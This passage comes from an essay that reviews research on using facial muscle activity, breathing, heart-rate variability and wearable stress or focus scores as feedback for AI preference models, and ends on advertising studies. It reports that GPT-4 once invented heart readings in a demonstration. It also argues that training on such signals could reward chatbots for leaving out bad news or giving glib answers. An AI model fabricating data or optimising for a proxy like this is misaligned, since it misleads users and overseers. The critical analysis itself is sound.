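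### Electrodes compared with a camera

Few people would wear electrodes on their faces to use a chatbot. A camera is easier, and market researchers already use face-reading software to test advertisements. In *Read My Face*, Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020) compared a widely used program, FaceReader 7, with EMG. They recorded 43 people looking at 60 photographs for three seconds each, and subtracted activity in the frowning muscle from activity in the smiling muscle to get a single EMG score. Averaged across people, this score correlated at 0.78 with how pleasant a picture was, compared with 0.63 for the software.

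The software was poor at detecting displeasure. Among the 24 unpleasant pictures, EMG still correlated at 0.58 with pleasantness, but the software's correlation was −0.07, or almost no relation. It could not distinguish the faces of people looking at mutilated bodies and polluted landscapes from those of people looking at household objects. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the program's categories fit textbook expressions of anger, fear and disgust better than the slight movements people make spontaneously. Later software may have improved, but a developer who wants to know when users dislike an answer should first check that the software can detect displeasure.

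The software also took two seconds longer than EMG to distinguish the kinds of picture, which EMG did within the first second. A reader covers about eight words in two seconds. The name of the software's "arousal" score can also mislead, because the score adds up all facial movement and followed unpleasantness more closely than arousal.

Among the 24 pleasant pictures, the EMG correlation fell to 0.41. The software's correlation was 0.51, but with so few pictures the difference could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to ordering 63% of pairs correctly, even after averaging the reactions of 43 people. It is much easier to tell a picture of a baby from one of a corpse than to tell which of two baby pictures is more pleasant, and a preference model's task is closer to the second.

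### Facial reactions to AI-generated images

*FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023) directly studied facial reactions to AI output. Thirty-three people from a university's volunteer pool wrote descriptions of images they wanted. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, made five images from each description. A webcam recorded participants' faces while they looked at a waiting page for five seconds and then at an image for five seconds. They rated each image from 1 to 7, ticked any emotions they had felt and, after the fifth image, ranked all five. The data cover 576 descriptions and 2,827 images.

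Software estimated the strength of 12 facial movements in each video frame. For each movement, the researchers subtracted the level at the start of the five seconds from the peak during them, to reduce the effect of a person's resting expression. Lowering the brows, which uses the frowning muscle, had the strongest correlation with ratings (−0.18). Wrinkling the nose was also associated with lower ratings (−0.09), while raising the outer brows (0.09) and pulling up the corners of the lips (0.08) were associated with higher ratings.

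Smiles were a poor sign of approval. They were more closely related to how far a rating lay from the middle of the scale, in either direction (0.14), than to the rating itself. They were most strongly associated with images that people called amusing, and had no statistically reliable link with images that people called satisfying. People may smile at an obvious mistake, such as a horse with five legs. A brow that stayed relaxed was the best sign of satisfaction.

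Feng and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from the 12 movements which of two images a person had ranked higher. They trained it on all participants but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. Because people wrote their own descriptions, every test used both a new person and new images. The network was right for 59.35% of 3,734 pairs. Three existing preference models, which use only the description and the image, were slightly more accurate on their own. All three improved when the researchers added the facial score.

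| Preference model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the facial score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 60.5% | 65.2% |
| PickScore | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| HPS v2 | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| All three combined | 65.8% | 68.6% |

The last row tests incremental validity, or whether the facial signal improves predictions when added to the other models. It raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or about 106 more correct pairs. The three models tended to be confident about the same pairs and the facial network about different ones, which explains how a weak signal could improve the combined predictions. The gain is less certain than its reported p-value (below 0.01) implies, because that calculation treats every pair as independent. All the pairs came from 33 people, and one ranking of five images yields up to ten pairs.

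An accuracy of 59% may be useful. Feng and colleagues point out that ImageReward was right for only 65% of pairs in its own developers' data. Those developers still used it to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, and people then preferred the tuned model's images 59% of the time. This is encouraging for weak signals in general, but ImageReward learned from people's stated preferences, and a facial score has different errors. Feng and colleagues did not train a generator on their facial scores, so their results don't show whether such training would produce better images or only funnier ones.

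The generator's age also matters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often garbled hands and faces, which gave viewers a reason to frown. Newer generators make fewer glaring mistakes, so two images from the same description are more often both acceptable. Viewers' faces would probably separate such images less well, judging by the drop that Höfling and colleagues found among pleasant pictures.

### From images to text

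Facial muscles respond to reading. In *Bodily Reactions to Emotional Words Referring to Own versus Other People's Emotions*, 29 people read positive, negative and neutral words. Positive words relaxed the frowning muscle, compared with neutral or negative ones, and made the smiling muscle more active. The frowning muscle relaxed more for positive words about another person than for positive words about the reader, so the response depends on more than a word's dictionary meaning.

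However, these responses were to the meaning of the words, not the quality of the writing. As with the unwelcome tax bill, a reader may frown at an honest answer about a cancer diagnosis and still approve of it. An answer that leaves out the survival rate will contain fewer unpleasant words, so training a chatbot to keep readers' brows relaxed would encourage it to omit bad news.

### When listeners copy a speaker's face

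A listener's expression may be more informative when compared with the speaker's. People tend to smile when someone they are talking to smiles, which psychologists call facial mimicry. Liron Amihai, Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues tested whether mimicry predicts choice in a study published in *Communications Psychology* in November 2025 (American Friends of Tel Aviv University, *TAU study*). As the researchers describe in a post, *Your Face Reveals What You Like*, one member of each pair read two short film synopses aloud, and the other chose the one they preferred. Listeners tended to choose the synopsis during which they had copied more of the reader's positive expressions. They were less likely to choose a synopsis when they had copied more negative expressions, but this effect was not statistically significant.

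How much listeners smiled or frowned did not by itself significantly predict their choice. The researchers think this is because they deliberately picked fairly neutral synopses and matched them in interest. The image results may therefore not extend to chatbots, whose competing answers are often just as closely matched.

Tel Aviv University's *When Your Face Decides Before You Do* calls mimicry "a better predictor of your choice than anything else". The researchers' own account says only that mimicry predicted choice better than the listener's facial expression did, which is a weak comparison because that expression predicted nothing reliably. Mimicry might also partly reflect the reader's performance. If a reader enjoyed one synopsis more and smiled over it, the listener might have smiled back and preferred that synopsis because of the delivery. The researchers also suggest that feedback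 from a person's own facial muscles may help form the preference, which would make mimicry partly a cause of the choice.

Mimicry does not always mean agreement, either. The British Psychological Society's *Facial mimicry happens when we disagree too* covers another 2025 study by Ravreby and colleagues, including Yeshurun. If further work supports its findings, people may copy expressions quickly and automatically to understand how someone feels, whether or not they agree.

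A written answer has no face to mimic, but the finding could still apply to voice assistants. People can hear a smile in a voice, and mimicry also predicted choices when participants heard recordings of an actress they could not see. The researchers could compare the listener's face with the actress's. A synthetic voice has no face, so a developer would have to estimate when the voice sounds like someone smiling, which adds another source of error.

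### Frowning from effort

The frowning muscle, the more dependable of the two for valence, also tightens when people concentrate. In *Amplitude and bilateral coherency of facial and jaw‐elevator EMG activity* (Van Boxtel and Jessurun, 1993), people repeatedly pressed one of two buttons depending on which signal appeared. The task gave them nothing to like or dislike. In the first experiment, the signals came as fast as each person could manage for 20 minutes. Activity in the frowning muscle, the forehead and the lower lip rose steadily, although performance stayed about the same. Van Boxtel and Jessurun concluded that people were working harder to keep up.

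People may have frowned because they were fed up after 20 minutes of unpleasant button-pressing. The second experiment only partly rules this out. The researchers raised the pace every two minutes, and the same three muscles became more active each time, but the faster periods also came later, when people had had more time to get annoyed.

*Facial and jaw-elevator EMG activity in relation to changes in performance level* (Waterink and van Boxtel, 1994) provides better evidence. Waterink and van Boxtel gave 45 people 20-minute versions of the task, some at a fixed pace and some at their own, and afterwards separated those whose performance held steady from those who declined. The three muscles became steadily more active in the first group. In the second, activity rose, then fell towards the end. This fall could mean that they had stopped trying so hard, whereas annoyance alone would not obviously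 fade in people who were doing worse.

A relaxed brow may therefore mean that a reader has given up. Someone who frowns through the first half of a confusing answer and then skims the rest might end with the same relaxed brow as someone who is pleased with it.

These experiments give little support to jaw clenching as a sign of strain, although it is a popular one. Activity in the temporalis, a muscle at the temple that closes the jaw, changed much less than activity in the frowning muscle, or not at all. Earlier studies found inconsistent links between mental effort and activity in limb muscles. Neither experiment recorded muscles in the neck or shoulders. The smiling muscle showed little activity until the pace exceeded what people could manage, so effort affects it less, but its activity has the V-shaped relation with pleasantness. A developer could use the frowning muscle, whose activity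 could reflect either dislike or effort, or the smiling muscle, whose activity could reflect either enjoyment or discomfort. Alternatively, a developer could combine the two and hope that the errors partly cancel out.

### Separating dislike from difficulty

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to pay off her mortgage early or put the money into her pension, and it gives her two answers. The first works through her tax relief, interest rate and early repayment penalty. She has to concentrate to follow it, but it is right and she prefers it. The second is a cheerful assurance that clearing debt is always wise. She finds it glib, but it takes no effort to read.

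Suppose also that her frowning muscle starts at 2 units, disapproval adds 2 and a difficult text adds 4. These invented numbers illustrate how the confusion arises.

| | Easy to follow | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| She approves | 2 | 6 |
| She disapproves | 4 | 8 |

She frowns more at the excellent, difficult answer (6) than at the glib one (4). A preference model that treated the smaller frown as a sign of preference would learn from her that the glib answer was better. After thousands of such comparisons, it would reward a chatbot for giving answers that take little effort to follow.

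An experiment that compared only good answers that were easy with bad answers that were hard could miss this. Researchers would find frowns of 2 and 8 and might attribute the whole difference of 6 to disapproval. A better experiment would include all four combinations. For each question, researchers could write a sound answer and one with a flaw that readers will notice, then write each in an easy version and a demanding one with the same content. After each answer, readers would say whether they approved of it and how hard they had found it to follow. The most important test would be whether, among answers that took equal effort, readers still frowned differently at those they approved of and those they did not.

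The answers would have to appear in random order, because brow tension can build up over 20 minutes whatever people think of the task, which would make the answers they read last look worst. Reading time would be an easy extra check on effort. An electrode on the lower lip might be another, since the lower lip tightened with effort in the Dutch experiments. If dislike affects the lower lip less than it affects the brow, software could use the difference in tension between the two to estimate how much of a frown comes from concentration.

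The effort of reading an answer can reflect its quality. If an answer is hard to follow because it is badly organised, a reader's frown correctly indicates a fault, and a developer who wanted clearer explanations could use that signal. But the frown does not show whether the difficulty comes from the writing or from the subject, such as a mortgage. Readers would also frown less if a hard explanation were removed instead of made clearer.

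The results on generated images say little about this problem, because looking at a picture for five seconds takes hardly any concentration.

### Speech, posture and being watched

Talking and chewing move the muscles around the mouth, so a person who dictates questions, reads aloud or eats at the desk will produce signals unrelated to approval. Höfling and colleagues note that face-reading software works best with good lighting, an uncovered face seen from the right angle, and no speech. They also turned away volunteers with beards or glasses.

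Posture complicates measurement even when volunteers cooperate. Feng and colleagues discarded video frames in which a participant's head was turned or tilted too far, and dropped a recording altogether if it lost more than a fifth of its frames. Their analysis of emotions covers 2,217 of the 2,827 images. The missing reactions may not be a random sample, because people sometimes turn away from things they dislike. Höfling and colleagues suggest that such head movements could signal displeasure. If so, the filter removed some of the clearest reactions. Tension in the neck and shoulders would be even harder to interpret, because those muscles also hold up the head and arms, and their tension changes whenever the person shifts in the chair.

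The presence of other people also affects facial expressions. *Affiliative zygomatic synchrony in co-present strangers*, a study of strangers watching films together, cites earlier findings that people in company often smile during negative experiences as well as positive ones. A user who shows a chatbot's answer to a colleague may smile out of politeness to the colleague.

A camera may have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues' participants checked their own faces in a webcam preview before each set of images, so they knew that someone would see their reactions. People can control their facial muscles, unlike their sweat glands. A paid rater who learned that frowns lowered an answer's score could hold back a frown or fake one, just as she could deliberately press the wrong button. The sensor would then record what she wanted to convey, which she could have told the developer directly.

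## Breathing, and the stress and focus scores of wearable devices

Nerve cells in the brainstem usually keep people breathing without thinking about it, and effort, emotion and speech all alter the rhythm. People can also control their breathing deliberately, so a paid rater could fake a change in breathing more easily than a sweat response. The rater could also disturb the recording by accident. Breathing can affect stress scores even from devices that have no breathing sensor, because it is a major source of heart rate variability, which many watches and rings use to calculate those scores.

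### What a breathing sensor records

Researchers usually measure breathing with a belt around the chest or abdomen. Each breath in stretches the belt, which changes an electrical signal, and software divides the signal into breaths. Researchers then calculate the breathing rate and estimate the depth, which is the amount of air inhaled per breath. Rate multiplied by depth gives the air inhaled per minute, so 15 breaths a minute of half a litre each come to 7.5 litres. A person can breathe faster without taking in more air if each breath becomes shallower.

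Belts are unobtrusive, but they measure the absolute depth of a breath only if researchers calibrate them carefully, as Grassmann, Vlemincx and colleagues explain in *Respiratory Changes in Response to Cognitive Load* (2016). A face mask or mouthpiece measures depth accurately, but wearing one can change how a person breathes. Some laboratories also measure the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. A low level at the end of an exhalation generally means that the person is breathing more than the body needs.

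Breathing also varies from one breath to the next. Researchers measure how much it varies in total, and how closely each breath resembles the one before. Sighs complicate both measures. *Sighs Shape Respiratory Variability and Pupil Dynamics* (Andrews, Melnychuk and Dockree, 2026) defines a sigh as a breath of at least twice the average volume. Among people breathing naturally during attention tasks, those who sighed more often also had more variable breathing overall, so a variability score may partly reflect how often a person sighs.

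People breathe in quickly and out slowly as they talk, which overrides their normal breathing rhythm. Grassmann and colleagues found four experiments that compared spoken with silent answers to mental tasks. Breathing sped up only when people answered aloud in one experiment, and only when they answered silently in two others. The reviewers recommend using breathing to measure mental load only while people are silent, which would exclude much of a conversation with a voice assistant.

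### Breathing under mental load

Grassmann and colleagues reviewed 54 experiments, averaging 32 participants each, that compared breathing at rest with breathing during tasks such as mental arithmetic, memorising or doing several things at once. Breathing usually became faster during the task, and faster still when the task became harder. Its depth mostly stayed the same. When the reviewers could calculate the size of a significant increase in breathing rate, it was usually large (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

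The typical effect is probably smaller than that. Only half of the studies reported enough data to calculate an effect size, the reviewers did so only for significant changes, and they saw signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The link with difficulty also may not hold outside the laboratory. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, an article on physiological measures of mental load, notes that breathing rate distinguished levels of difficulty in experiments with a single task but apparently not in driving studies.

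More than half of the experiments in the review averaged breathing over three to five minutes, and a person can read about 720 words in three minutes. So a belt might show that a long session with a chatbot was hard work, but it could not easily show which of two short answers was harder. Reading an answer also usually takes less effort than mental arithmetic, so the change in breathing would probably be smaller.

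Grassmann and colleagues distinguish mental load, which people may experience as a welcome challenge, from stress, which involves feelings such as anxiety or frustration. A developer would want to know which of the two a demanding answer had caused, and the depth of a person's breathing might help show this. When experimenters gave people running feedback on their performance, which may be stressful, breathing mostly became shallower. Without feedback, it did not significantly change. Other research has found shallower breathing in anxiety and sadness. But the only experiment that directly compared the same task with and without feedback found no significant difference in any breathing measure.

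Variability in breathing is no more dependable. *Breathing variability*, a review written for anaesthetists, describes an experiment in which stressful arithmetic made breathing rate 13% more variable and depth 50% more variable than watching a documentary did. In another experiment, doing several mental tasks at once made breathing rate 30% less variable.

A sigh doesn't necessarily mean that someone is exasperated with a chatbot. Two studies in Grassmann and colleagues' review found that people sighed more when doing mental arithmetic, perhaps because a sigh resets irregular breathing. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* reports that both grief and happiness can make people sigh, and that people sigh about once every five minutes anyway. At that rate, someone who read chatbot answers for an hour would sigh about 12 times even if every answer were excellent.

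### Breathing and emotion

Breathing could still show what a person likes if it responded differently to pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Frans Boiten and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in *Emotions and respiratory patterns. Review and critical analysis* (1994) and concluded that breathing reflects general features of an emotional response, which depend on what the situation requires of the person. They proposed three features: how calm or excited people are, how relaxed or tense they are, and whether they cope actively or passively. Pleasantness was not among them, so a breathing sensor's readings could be similar for delight and fury.

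Later experiments mostly support the link with arousal. Gomez, Filippou and colleagues (2016), in *Breathing and affective picture processing across the adult lifespan*, showed pictures to younger, middle-aged and older adults. As the pictures became more arousing, people in all three groups breathed out more quickly and had less carbon dioxide in their breath at the end of each exhalation.

*Effects of arousal and valence on standing kinematics and kinetics*, a 2025 experiment with young men, varied valence and arousal separately. The men breathed more deeply when the material was more arousing, and they breathed faster when it was pleasant than when it was neutral. This is some evidence that breathing rate responds to valence when arousal is controlled, but a preference model would need a difference between pleasant and unpleasant material, and the reported difference was between pleasant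 and neutral. Mental effort also speeds up breathing, so a reader who breathes faster while reading an answer may be enjoying it or struggling with it.

*The regulatory effect of choice in Situation Selection* comes closer to testing preference, because its participants chose some of the pictures they saw. After a few seconds, their breathing slowed more for pictures they had chosen than for pictures the experimenters had imposed. This happened with both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so their breathing seems to have responded to having a choice, regardless of what they chose. Researchers who let users pick between two answers, then record their breathing as they read the one they picked, could therefore mistake the effect of having a choice for a sign that users like the answer.

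Combining breathing with other signals can separate some emotions. *Cardiovascular, electrodermal, and respiratory response patterns to fear- and sadness-inducing films* reports that heart, skin and breathing measures together distinguished frightening, sad and neutral films with 85% accuracy. However, fear and sadness are both unpleasant, whereas a developer would need to separate satisfaction from dissatisfaction. Movement on the screen may also have helped to tell the films apart.

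These experiments compared breathing with task difficulty, felt emotion, or control over what people saw. Participants were not asked to judge the quality of a text or an AI's answer, so the experiments don't measure how well breathing predicts approval.

### From heartbeats to a stress score

Few people wear a breathing belt, but many wear a watch or ring that scores their stress. Manufacturers generally keep their exact formulas secret, but the first steps in calculating a score are standard. *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface* (Gellisch and Burr, 2025) describes a version of them in detail.

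1. A sensor detects each heartbeat. A chest strap picks up the heart's electrical activity, while a watch or ring shines light into the skin and detects the pulse of blood.
2. Software measures the time between beats and removes likely errors. Gellisch and Burr discarded intervals shorter than 300 milliseconds or longer than 2,000, which correspond to 200 and 30 beats per minute, and then smoothed out isolated spikes.
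3. The software calculates how much the intervals vary. A common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences.
4. The device compares the result with the wearer's own usual values, because variability differs greatly between people.
5. A motion sensor checks whether the wearer is moving. Exercise also raises heart rate and reduces variability, so the device may withhold a score while the person is active.
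6. The device converts the result to a scale. Garmin's stress score, for example, runs from 0 to 100.

The formula for RMSSD, where RR is an interval between beats and N is the number of intervals, is

RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (N − 1) ]

Take five successive intervals of 800, 850, 790, 830 and 810 milliseconds. The differences between neighbours are 50, −60, 40 and −20. Their squares add up to 8,100, the average of the four squares is 2,025, and the square root is 45 milliseconds. If the wearer's usual value at rest is 60 and normally varies by about 15 either way, 45 is one step below usual. A device that set the usual value at 50 points and added 20 for each step down would show a stress score of 70. (The usual value and the scoring rule are invented.)

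The score depends on choices the wearer never sees. Gellisch and Burr smoothed their data by replacing each interval with the middle value of three neighbours. Doing this to the five intervals above leaves 800, 830 and 810, and lowers RMSSD from 45 to about 25. Smoothing removes false spikes, but it can also remove some of the variation the device is supposed to measure. The baseline can also shift. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that a smart ring classed more minutes as high stress, and more as high recovery, after the first few days of their study. They suggest that this may be partly because the ring was still being calibrated to each wearer.

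The device measures a drop in heart rate variability in someone who is sitting still, then labels it stress. The drop has many possible causes, including caffeine, illness, excitement and faster breathing. If a demanding answer makes a reader breathe faster, their heart rate variability will tend to fall, and the watch may then report as stress what Grassmann and colleagues would call mental load. Researchers still disagree about whether to correct heart rate variability for breathing.

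### Stress scores and people's own reports

Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues compared stress scores with self-reports in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science*. Nearly 800 students wore Garmin watches for three months and answered short questionnaires on their phones several times a day. For most students, the watch's stress score had little or no relation to how stressed they said they felt. Its estimate of their energy matched reported tiredness somewhat better, and its sleep measures agreed best with self-reports.

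Other comparisons show better but still modest results. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a 2012 review that found only a weak correspondence between emotional and bodily responses to acute stress. They also cite research linking ring data to perceived stress, including a study that used students' sleep data. Sleep data may be easier to use because a night provides hours of recording from someone lying still. Another study they cite tested chatbot conversations as a response whenever a wearable detected stress, and only a fraction of the detected events warranted any intervention.

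Makers of wearables could reply that the watch may be right even when the person disagrees with it. People can get used to a stressful job and stop noticing its effects, and a questionnaire captures only what they notice. This is a reasonable argument for wearing the device to monitor one's health. It is a much weaker argument for using the scores in a preference model, where the aim is to learn what the person thinks of an answer. People can be under strain without realising it, but they can hardly disapprove of a paragraph they have just read without having formed an opinion of it. If the watch did detect hidden strain while someone was reading, the cause would more likely be their job than the paragraph.

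Siepe and colleagues' result also covers only the step from bodily signals to reported stress. A preference model would then have to infer from that stress whether the person approves of the AI's output, which is harder.

### Focus scores

A stress score depends on an assumption about what a change in heart rhythm means, but a focus score can be based on how well a person performs, which developers can check. Neurable, a neurotechnology startup, takes this approach using headphones with fabric electrodes that record brain activity. According to Military Times, the company's algorithm relates brain signals to people's speed and accuracy on tasks done with and without distraction. It can then compare a new recording with the patterns that accompanied good and poor performance. When the wearer's signals resemble those that accompany fading attention, an app suggests a "Brain Break".

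This is a sounder basis than most stress scores have, because measures of speed and accuracy don't depend on a theory of emotion. The headphones cost $500. The US Air Force is paying for a $1.2 million project to test the approach in other headsets. The project will study how brain signals relate to performance with and without pressure, for example to memory when people are rested and when they are short of sleep.

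The score still predicts performance, which is different from approval. An accountant who spots an error in a chatbot's summary of a new tax rule may concentrate harder. If the summary is correct and clear, she may skim it and let her mind wander. A preference model that rewarded focus would favour the summary with the error. Rewarding low focus would be no better, because people also concentrate on answers they find absorbing. The calibration may not carry over to reading, either, because reading does not usually involve button presses that can be scored as right or wrong.

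Focus scores might be more useful for checking votes than for replacing them. A rater whose attention has faded may be choosing almost at random, so a developer could give those votes less weight. To justify this, the developer would have to show that raters choose less consistently when their focus scores are low, which could be tested by having them judge some pairs twice. The same test might also show that response times identify unreliable votes just as well, without headphones.

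### A chatbot connected to a heart monitor

Gellisch and Burr built their heart-rate software to give a chatbot data from a person's body. A chest strap sent the time between heartbeats to a small computer, which recalculated heart-rate variability every five seconds from the last minute of data. OpenAI's GPT-4 could fetch the results during a conversation. It presented them in tables and charts, commented on signs of stress, and adapted its tone.

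In one demonstration, GPT-4 asked a participant an easy general-knowledge question and then a hard one, and retrieved the heart data after each answer.

| Measure | After the easy question | After the hard question | Usual interpretation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 58.4 | 65.5 | More activated |
| RMSSD (milliseconds) | 52.4 | 25.7 | Less relaxed |
| Successive intervals differing by more than 50 ms | 20.6% | 10.5% | Less relaxed |
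| LF/HF ratio | 1.30 | 0.49 | Less stressed |

The LF/HF ratio compares slow waves in the heart rhythm with fast ones, and many people treat a high ratio as a sign of stress. Here it fell after the hard question, so a chatbot that relied on it would have classified the participant as more relaxed, while the other measures suggested more activation. Gellisch and Burr warn that the ratio is controversial, because the parasympathetic branch, which calms the heart, also contributes to the slow waves. A minute of data is also very little for calculating the ratio, because the slowest waves included last 25 seconds and fewer than three of them fit in a minute.

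The experiment used one easy question followed by one hard question, so nobody can tell whether the difficulty, the order or chance caused the changes. In AlphaGalileo's *When Machines Learn to Feel*, Gellisch calls it a proof of concept and not a validated psychophysiological study. In about two hours of final testing, the researchers had to prompt GPT-4 again six times to restore access to the data, and once it made up heart readings. They report that adjustments to the software fixed this. Users of such a system can't easily notice an invented reading, which makes it a particular risk.

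The demonstration showed that a language model can receive heart data during a conversation. It did not test whether the data contained any information about what the participant thought of GPT-4's replies, because the participant did not rate them.

### Offering help at the right moment

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, used bodily signals more narrowly, to decide when to offer help. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and history while electrodes on two fingers measured their skin conductance. Software also recorded how often they changed the mouse's vertical direction and how long they let it hover. When the software classified someone as struggling, it offered an explanation from Llama 2, a language model from 2023.

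The software calculated one estimate of overload from skin conductance and another from the mouse, and used whichever was higher. Both estimates also took into account whether the question was known to be easy or hard. If the result exceeded a threshold, the software offered help. The threshold changed after each question. For example, it fell by four points if the software had offered no help and the person had answered wrongly, and rose by four if the person had declined help and answered correctly. In two control conditions, the researchers reversed these adjustments or made them at random.

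After each question, people said whether they had needed help. The software's judgement matched what they said 61% of the time when the threshold adjusted properly, 48% when it adjusted at random and 43% when the adjustments were reversed. People also answered 62% of the questions correctly with proper adjustments, 55% with random ones and 51% with reversed ones.

These results are evidence for the adjustment rule, because all three conditions used the same sensors and starting model. The rule learned from whether people answered correctly and whether they accepted help, but in ordinary use a chatbot seldom has data on whether the user's answer is correct. The study had no condition without skin conductance, so it does not show how much that measurement contributed.

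The 61% is also only about six percentage points better than software without sensors would have done by offering help on every question. With the proper adjustments, the software offered help on 70% of questions and missed a little over a fifth of the cases in which people said they needed it. Together with the 61%, those figures imply that people said they needed help on roughly 55% of questions, which is how often a constant offer would have been right. The question about needing help also stayed on the screen when an explanation appeared, so reading the explanation may have made people more likely to say they had needed one.

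People who decide they need help are judging their own knowledge, which is different from approving of the explanation. Liu and colleagues' participants rated the system after each block of 20 questions, and found it more efficient, dependable and benevolent when the threshold adjusted properly. They did not rate each explanation, so nobody could compare those ratings with skin conductance. In interviews, seven participants complained that the explanations were wordy or took effort to use. Such explanations might also raise skin conductance, and a system that treats every rise as a need for help could respond with more text.

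### A chatbot that remembers ring data

*MEM-STRESS* tested wearable data over a much longer period, four weeks. Shimgekar and colleagues gave 30 adults a chatbot that drew on data from an Oura smart ring and summaries of past conversations. Another 30 used a version that had only the summaries. Every other day, participants discussed a recent source of stress with the chatbot, which suggested coping exercises.

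The ring produced about 160 measurements a day, too many to include in each conversation. Software compared the latest day with the person's average and wrote a short statement about each measurement, such as how far sleep had fallen. It treated changes below 5% as stable. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then summarised what the changes might mean. The chatbot was told to give priority to the person's account if the data conflicted with it.

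One conversation shows why that instruction was sensible. A participant felt bad about a few unproductive days, and their ring had recorded more activity but less recovery and lower heart rate variability. The chatbot told them that their body was showing signs of stress. The participant explained that they had been travelling with their partner. The ring had correctly detected a change, but its data did not show the cause.

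People noticed the use of ring data, and many liked it. In a final questionnaire, 44% of the ring group praised the chatbot's tailored responses, compared with 14% of the other group. But the two groups rated its recommendations about equally. Reported stress, on a scale from 0 to 40, fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the groups, and the ring group started with slightly higher stress, so part of its fall may have been a return to normal.

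Almost half of the ring group reported problems with the sensor or tracking. The ring sometimes logged a run as swimming, and one participant said the chatbot had called their sleep bad when they had slept well and the ring had given them a high score. An error like this could lower someone's opinion of the chatbot without changing their pulse.

Heart rate averaged about 76 beats per minute during conversations and about 80 in the hours before and after. People usually sit down to type, which could explain the difference, and Shimgekar and colleagues do not attribute it to the chatbot or use it to judge the replies. Participants rated the recommendations once, at the end of the study. The researchers compared these ratings between the two groups, but not with each person's ring readings. Most of the ring's measurements summarise a whole day, so they could not have shown which reply a person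 liked.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some uses of bodily signals. It defines emotion recognition systems as AI systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their main shortcomings. Specificity and generalisability closely resemble the conditions that Cacioppo and Tassinary set in 1990 for inferring a mental state from a bodily signal. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A person paid to rate a chatbot's answers is at work, and the European Commission's guidelines include virtual spaces in their definition of "workplace". The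 preamble lists satisfaction and amusement as emotions, so a system that inferred from a rater's pulse whether an answer had satisfied her could well fall under the ban. A developer might argue that the system measures mental effort, or a judgement about a text, and that neither is an emotion. That argument would be easier to make for a focus score than for a biometric preference model designed to detect how much people like an answer. The Act also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, but a company that collected raters' signals to train a commercial chatbot would struggle to rely on that exemption.

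## Advertising: whether bodily measures add to asking people

Companies were recording the brain activity of people watching advertisements before the word "neuromarketing" appeared in 2002. Unlike most research on chatbots, advertising research can use sales as an outcome that depends on neither the sensor nor the questionnaire. If viewers say they liked an advertisement but their bodily signals suggest they didn't, sales figures can help show which measure better predicted the advertisement's success.

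### The case against asking

Sellers of these methods argue that the body reveals what people cannot or will not say. Cherubino, Martinez-Levy and colleagues (2019) make the same argument in their review of the field, *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures*. They argue that interviews and surveys depend on people describing their feelings accurately and honestly, and can capture only the feelings people are aware of. They add that much of decision-making is fast and automatic, so people often misjudge what they will choose, and that sensors could register the automatic part. The review lists BrainSigns, a company in Rome, among its authors' affiliations, so some of them may have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

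Cherubino and colleagues argue that surveys fail, citing studies that put the failure rate of new products at 90%. But a product can fail because it costs too much or a rival copies it, and the figure doesn't show that sensors would have predicted which products would succeed any better than surveys did.

### Six methods against sales

Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, tested this question directly, with funding from the Advertising Research Foundation and corporate sponsors. They showed 37 television advertisements, each 30 seconds long, to 277 people in separate groups. One group of 186 answered questionnaires about how much they liked each advertisement, how well they knew the product and whether they would buy it, and later took a surprise recognition test. Some of them also took an implicit test, which measures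 how quickly people sort images while pairing them with pleasant or unpleasant words. In other groups of about 30 people each, the researchers tracked eye movements and recorded sweat, heart rate and breathing, or recorded EEG, or used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain.

The researchers had sales results for 26 of the advertisements. The outcome they studied was advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. Among the advertisements with a clear positive effect, the average elasticity was 0.14, so 10% more advertising would raise sales by about 1.4%.

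They then used regression, which finds the weighted combination of measures that best matches the elasticities. R² is the share of the variation in elasticities that this combination explains, from 0 to 1. A regression that uses only the questionnaires will predict too little for some advertisements and too much for others. A bodily measure has incremental validity if it helps to explain these errors. But if hearts slow during advertisements that people like, and those advertisements sell, heart rate will predict sales even though a company that has already asked people what they like gains nothing by measuring it. Boksem and Smidts (2015), in *Brain Responses to Movie Trailers Predict Individual Preferences for Movies*, set the same condition for EEG recordings of people watching trailers.

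Adding any measure to a regression, even the number of letters in the slogan, tends to raise R² a little, because the regression can use it to fit chance differences. Researchers therefore often report an adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of advertisements and p the number of predictors. Each new predictor lowers the result unless it explains enough additional variation. Venkatraman and colleagues started with 14 predictors, which covered the questionnaire results and differences between companies, then added each of the other methods in turn.

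| Added to the questionnaires | People measured | Adjusted R² | p-value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 0.54 | |
| Implicit test | 58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Eye tracking | 29 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Sweat, heart rate and breathing | 29 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| EEG | 29 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| fMRI | 29 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

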